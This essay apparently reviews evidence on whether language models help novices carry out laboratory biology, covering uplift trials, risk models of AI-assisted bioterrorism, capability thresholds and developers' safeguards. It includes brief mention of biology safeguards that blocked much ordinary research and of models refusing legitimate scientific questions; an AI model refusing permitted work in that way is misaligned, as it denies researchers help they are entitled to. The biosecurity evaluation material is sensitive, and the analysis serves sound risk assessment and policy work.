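Many people took the result to confirm that tacit knowledge is the real barrier. Others thought the models had not been good enough. Researchers at SecureBio and the policy institute RAND went through the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out which explanation was right. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November, concentrates on DNA assembly, where participants had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing anything by hand.

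In the original records, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested the right materials and only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the bottleneck. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong items, and then used the wrong ones. Going by the notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues count only 29 people who used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the manual part was as high as 41%. The 29 may have been the more careful participants, so the others might not have done as well even with the right materials.

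The models had often given wrong advice and responded badly to poorly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, and suggest that a new trial could show more uplift. That inference is reasonable for a task with a large computational part, but much less so for cell culture, where participants already got usable instructions from the 2025 models.

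The participants' habits were probably also to blame. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can comment on a photograph of an experiment. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to think that chatbots were helping them less, while the internet group grew more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

### Smaller trials, and a larger effect on a computer

Los Alamos National Laboratory, OpenAI's partner in the study that was unfinished when o1-preview came out, published a ten-person pilot in December 2025. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 succeeded on their first attempt, as did one of the five who had only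 the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the internet group, but one success on the first attempt and one on the second add up to two.

Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the pilot did not measure what people could do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and draw lessons about study design instead. They recommend a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can finish, since otherwise there is no room to detect uplift, which is the problem in Righetti's case where both groups succeed. They also advise dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and think such studies should prioritise detailed observation over statistical significance.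 The Active Site trial supports their view that recording each step is valuable. It also shows a difficulty with recommending such a hard task, because almost nobody may finish it even with AI.

There is little other laboratory evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift, but a trial that small could have detected only an enormous effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI has not published the details, and the correlation may exist because persistent people both ask more questions and do better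 work. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of AI did not clearly predict success at cell culture, though the estimate was too imprecise to contradict AISI's finding.

The effects are much larger when no laboratory is involved. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance.

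Part of the contrast between AI's factor-of-four benefit on a computer and its factor of 1.4 in the laboratory comes from the use of ratios. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the computer-based study, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points. In the laboratory trial, AI was associated with a gain of 13 or 14 points in cell culture, but the ratio was only 1.25 because so many people succeeded without it. However, cell culture was the best case for AI, and there was no gain on the full core sequence. The computer-based result also depends on fewer people than it appears to, because only ten participants did the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet, while the other 47 mostly did one coding task each.

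As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger or newer laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on the 153-person trial for its account of laboratory work. Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, writes in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. It also had a few novices write plans with either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and concluded that neither offers material uplift. The evidence for this is weak, because the sample was so small and the result was not statistically significant.

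### Whether novices are the right people to test

One critic of the trial argued that researchers should study the people most likely to attempt an attack instead of measuring novice uplift, because AI will help experts before it helps beginners, and experts matter more for the worst outcomes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes a milder point, suggesting that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices.

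The trial does little to settle this. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practice in the main techniques, so they were comparing people with almost no experience to people with slightly more. The trial included few biology graduates, the group Jia and colleagues worry about, and few people who had spent a month doing this work in a laboratory.

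Testing novices is still useful because developers have written their capability thresholds around people with modest training. A trial on novices therefore bears directly on the claims companies make when they release a model, but it can't support a claim that the model is safe whoever uses it.

Righetti concedes much of this in his February 2026 essay for METR. He writes that the trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. Studies of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be substantially harder to run, because such teams are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to start piloting these studies now.

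He also warns that trials may understate what AI can do in the real world. A trial measures the model and its user together, and both users and the outside developers who build tools around a model may take months to learn how to get good help from it. He says trials are perhaps "first among equals" as sources of evidence, but thinks policymakers should not rely on them alone.

Righetti nevertheless thinks the result is informative about many other threats, partly because models' benchmark scores in different fields tend to rise together. This is the least convincing part of his reading. The trial's most important finding was that high benchmark scores did not lead to success in the laboratory, so a correlation between benchmarks is weak grounds for extending the result to chemists or expert virologists.

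## From test results to decisions

After a trial, someone still has to decide whether the result justifies acting. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* lists the actions Righetti had in mind in 2024. A company might have to keep its model's weights private and guard them against theft, make the model refuse harmful requests even when people try hard to get around its refusals, and perhaps pause development until it had done all this. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards. These measures cost the company money and deprive other people of some of the model's benefits, so Righetti doubted that a good score on a written test would persuade decision-makers to take them.

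### Agreeing on the test first

Righetti wants to convince sceptics partly because of a principle he quotes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think a government owes people an especially good explanation when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall unevenly. A law that forced a few companies to pause would be such a policy.

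One objection to the principle is that reasonable people can also reject the belief that a model is harmless, and the people an epidemic would kill have not agreed to the risk. The principle also applies only to governments, and a company can restrict its own product without anyone's permission. Still, a government will struggle to pass or keep an expensive rule if many of the relevant experts think the danger is imaginary.

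Righetti therefore wanted people to agree, before anyone knew how models would do, on a test that would clearly justify action. It would then be harder for a sceptic who had accepted the design to dismiss a pass because the laboratory was too well equipped, or for somebody who expected danger to dismiss a failure because novices were the wrong people to test, as one critic of the Active Site trial did.

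Choosing the pass mark is harder than choosing the test. In an early study of biological risk, OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 on participants' written answers as a reason for increased concern. It acknowledged that this threshold was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who was judging.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

One way to choose a pass mark is to work out how much harm each result would imply. Righetti tried this for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considers a single scenario, in which one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

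Righetti's model starts from the number of people with the means to try to start an epidemic. It then uses estimates of how many could do the laboratory work, how many would escape detection, how many would want to try, how often an attempt would succeed and how many people would die. Righetti based these estimates on past cases, interviews and forecasting surveys, and ran 100,000 simulations to see how the uncertainties combine.

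He then asks what would change if AI crossed two thresholds, each defined as a test result. AI would cross the laboratory threshold if, in a three-month randomised trial, it raised the share of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) graduates who complete the work by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. It would cross the planning threshold if graduates using it wrote attack plans that a panel of national security judges scored at 7 out of 9 on average. In an earlier study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

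| | Baseline | AI past both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The brackets show 90% intervals, and the right-hand column is for the case where nobody adds safeguards. Expected deaths are an average over many possible years, nearly all of which have no such epidemic.

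The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters, and the table gives their medians. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have moved their estimates closer to his. Even so, they disagreed so much that some of their ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. The experts alone estimated a much smaller effect on deaths than Righetti did, with their median rising only from 5,000 to 7,000.

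Righetti values his 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His summary gives the definition as $100 billion, but the OpenAI wording he quotes requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions. The estimate clearly meets the first criterion. It meets the second only loosely, since $100 billion is at the very bottom of that range and is based on a US agency's standard dollar value for a life. The quoted definition also describes harm that occurs, whereas 12,000 is an average dominated by a small chance of far more deaths. The definition doesn't specify how likely such harm must be to count.

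The trial result also accounts for less of the increase than it first appears to. If the STEM graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10% and nothing else changes, the model's expected deaths stay below 10,000. To reach 14,000, Righetti also assumes that AI would help trained biologists and that more people would attempt an attack once they thought they could succeed. A laboratory trial on novices would measure neither. Righetti acknowledges this and says that such interactions drive much of the risk. But a sceptic could accept a trial's result, reject the assumption that more people would attempt an attack, and end up with a much lower estimate of deaths.

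His conclusion is milder than he expected in 2024, when he thought a pass on his gold-standard test would justify massive costs for companies. For a fairly similar result, the 2025 report recommends targeted safeguards, comparable to requiring seat belts rather than banning cars, because tens of thousands of expected deaths a year must be weighed against other public health priorities. It reserves stronger measures for worse scenarios, such as one in which AI also helps people identify new dangerous viruses and expected deaths reach about 50,000 a year.

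Mid-2025 models fell short of the laboratory threshold. In the Active Site trial, a rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group, and the tasks were easier than the ones Righetti specified.

### What forecasters would make of a larger effect

Parry and colleagues similarly asked the 77 forecasters who had predicted the trial's results how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The forecasters then imagined that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with newer models. With that fivefold uplift, the median rose to 0.7%.

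The forecasters thought a large effect in a trial would roughly double the risk, while Righetti's scenario multiplies it by about seven. The difference is partly because the forecasters' 0.3% includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, and that part of the risk would not grow if chatbots taught novices. In absolute terms the increases are closer, at 0.4 percentage points for the forecasters, 0.5 for Righetti's reviewers and about 0.9 for Righetti. The comparison is rough, because Righetti's scenario includes help with planning and counts smaller epidemics.

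Parry and colleagues also recorded how forecasters revised their estimates of the risk after the real result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change after a result that surprised most of them counts somewhat against the hope that a hard test would settle the argument. The estimates did move much closer together, although the forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then.

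### Trials twice a year, and safeguards before them

Trials are slow, and developers launched four new frontier models while the Active Site participants were at work. A company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. In his February 2026 essay for METR, Righetti accepts that nobody can run a trial for every model, and proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, that each cover several models. Developers would still run benchmarks at every release, and the trials would help them work out what the scores mean for people in a laboratory. If decision-makers needed continuous evidence, organisers could recruit continuously and give each new participant the latest models.

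Righetti argues that money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and he estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models tend to overtake the experts within months, and the benchmark then loses much of its value for ruling out danger. AI companies could pool money for trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, and the Active Site trial took four people more than a year. Righetti ran that trial with Active Site and uses the essay to encourage people to join the organization, so he is not a neutral judge of where the money should go.

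The $1.9 million trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect. At the completion rates Active Site observed, a trial would need roughly 300 to 400 people in each group, four or five times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Righetti says that most of the costs are fixed and that giving participants another model is easy. This is true if participants may use any model they like, but comparing one model with another would take more groups and more people. Two trials a year, each large enough to detect moderate effects, would therefore cost well above $4 million a year, though this is still a small amount for an AI company.

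The schedule works only if developers can reverse a release. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows more uplift than expected, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He makes an exception for releases that can't be reversed. He does not name open-weight models, but they are the obvious example, because anyone can download them and the developer cannot recall the copies. Developers of those models have to collect the evidence before release, when they have the least time to do so.

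Righetti also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them. The classifiers that screen for dangerous biology requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for an alarming result would have to rush this work or delay its product. Using the classifiers early also gives developers time to reduce how often a model refuses legitimate scientific questions.

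Anthropic's experience supports him on the last point and shows a drawback of early safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that the original safeguards had been blocking a lot of ordinary biology.

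### Developers acted without proof

In 2024, Righetti worried that decision-makers would consider even expert-level test scores too weak as evidence to act on. Anthropic and OpenAI have since taken some action based on such scores.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic describes this as a precaution. The model's test results had improved, so the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic STEM backgrounds develop weapons. The protections included tighter security for the model's weights and measures narrowly focused on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

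Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and treated it as high risk in biology and chemistry. OpenAI admitted in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Ten months earlier, for o1-preview, it had relied on the claim that novices lacked hands-on skill. Now it was adding safeguards without proof that a model could make up for that missing skill.

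These decisions refute the stronger version of Righetti's worry. However, both companies released the models, choosing measures that let them keep selling, and neither has yet accepted anything like a long pause over biology on weak evidence. Voluntary precautions also bind only the companies that take them, and several other developers had not said whether they ran biology tests.

By 2026 the precaution had become routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as high risk in biology and chemistry. Anthropic went further in its wording in September 2026, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Previously, it had said only that it could not rule the danger out. No published laboratory trial directly supports that judgment. The one large trial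 found no clear effect, though it tested models more than a year older.

Anthropic's tests now focus on a higher threshold, whether a model can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, it had teams of specialists use the model on demanding research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were.

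This is close to the research on expert teams that Righetti wanted people to start piloting. But the figures of 15 days and 13 participants both rest on judgements about what would have happened without AI, and the Active Site forecasts show how wrong such judgements can be. Models take the new tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 by themselves, so the effect on people has to be inferred.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the higher threshold, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have crossed it. An agreement in advance would specify that score. Anthropic has also changed the threshold. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. A developer that writes the threshold, picks the tests and interprets the results can revise any of them after seeing how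 a model performs. Outside reviewers ask for more tests with human participants and more independent testing in MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

Another proposal comes from *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, which notes that Anthropic adds protections against novel weapons even though it says its models fall short of the threshold for them. The essay recommends a series of warning levels so that outsiders can follow the decisions a company makes between thresholds.

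### How much evidence is enough

Peppin and colleagues argued in 2024 that the evidence of biological risk from AI was weak, and Righetti counts them among those who regard the discussion as speculative. The Active Site result supports their view for the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence of danger does not establish that a model is safe.

Ho and Berg of Epoch AI suspected that sceptics were setting the bar too high. They have a point, because no ethical experiment could satisfy a sceptic who will accept nothing less than novices making a real weapon. Others would act much sooner, and Righetti acknowledged in 2024 that some biosecurity experts were already alarmed by models' results on written tests. Anthropic came close to those experts' position when it based its decision about Claude Opus 4 on improving test results, before any large trial had reported.

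Part of this dispute disappears once people specify which action a test result is supposed to justify. In the invented example of an easy and a hard test, a model that passed the easy test had a 15% chance of being dangerous, compared with 82% for one that passed the hard test. After a pass on the easy test, a safeguard that would fully prevent the harm is worth having if it costs less than 15% of what the harm would cost. After a pass on the hard test, that limit rises to 82%, more than five times as high. Benchmark results can therefore justify a filter on dangerous questions even when they are far too weak to justify a pause.

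Developers can also reduce how much safeguards hinder research. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The public gets Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. If vetting works, a safeguard gets in the way of less research, and a company needs less evidence to justify it.

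### Official triggers

Governments need the kind of justification Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but they have mostly let companies decide which test results should trigger action. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report those risks. They use different methods, baselines and formats, so regulators struggle to compare models. Righetti and his co-authors wrote the STREAM standard to solve this problem.

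President Trump and the leaders of some of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Superintelligence on 6 October 2026. It covers internal monitoring, independent assessments and board oversight. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) objects that companies still largely decide for themselves when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Panjabi wants specific triggers, each with an action attached. He gives an example from 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unusual rise in cases and advised against alerting the president. He says the trigger protected them from both dismissing a real emergency and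 escalating a false one. Righetti also argues for agreeing in advance, and this example shows it working in another field. Bird flu was an easier case, though, because health officials can look for spread in hospital records, while measuring uplift requires a good study.

For AI, Panjabi would watch for three triggers: a non-expert using AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement, an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, and proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He pairs these with independent testing before release, tools for tracing AI-designed sequences, and wider screening by companies that make DNA. Some of these measures would have to exist before the triggers could work. Without independent testers, for instance, nobody may notice that non-experts are succeeding. Wider screening depends partly on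 a bipartisan Senate bill, which by October had not moved since January.

A repeat of the Active Site trial could provide the proof Panjabi wants about hands-on experience. He does not say how large a reduction would count as substantial, whereas Righetti at least sets a numerical threshold that others can dispute before the next trial.
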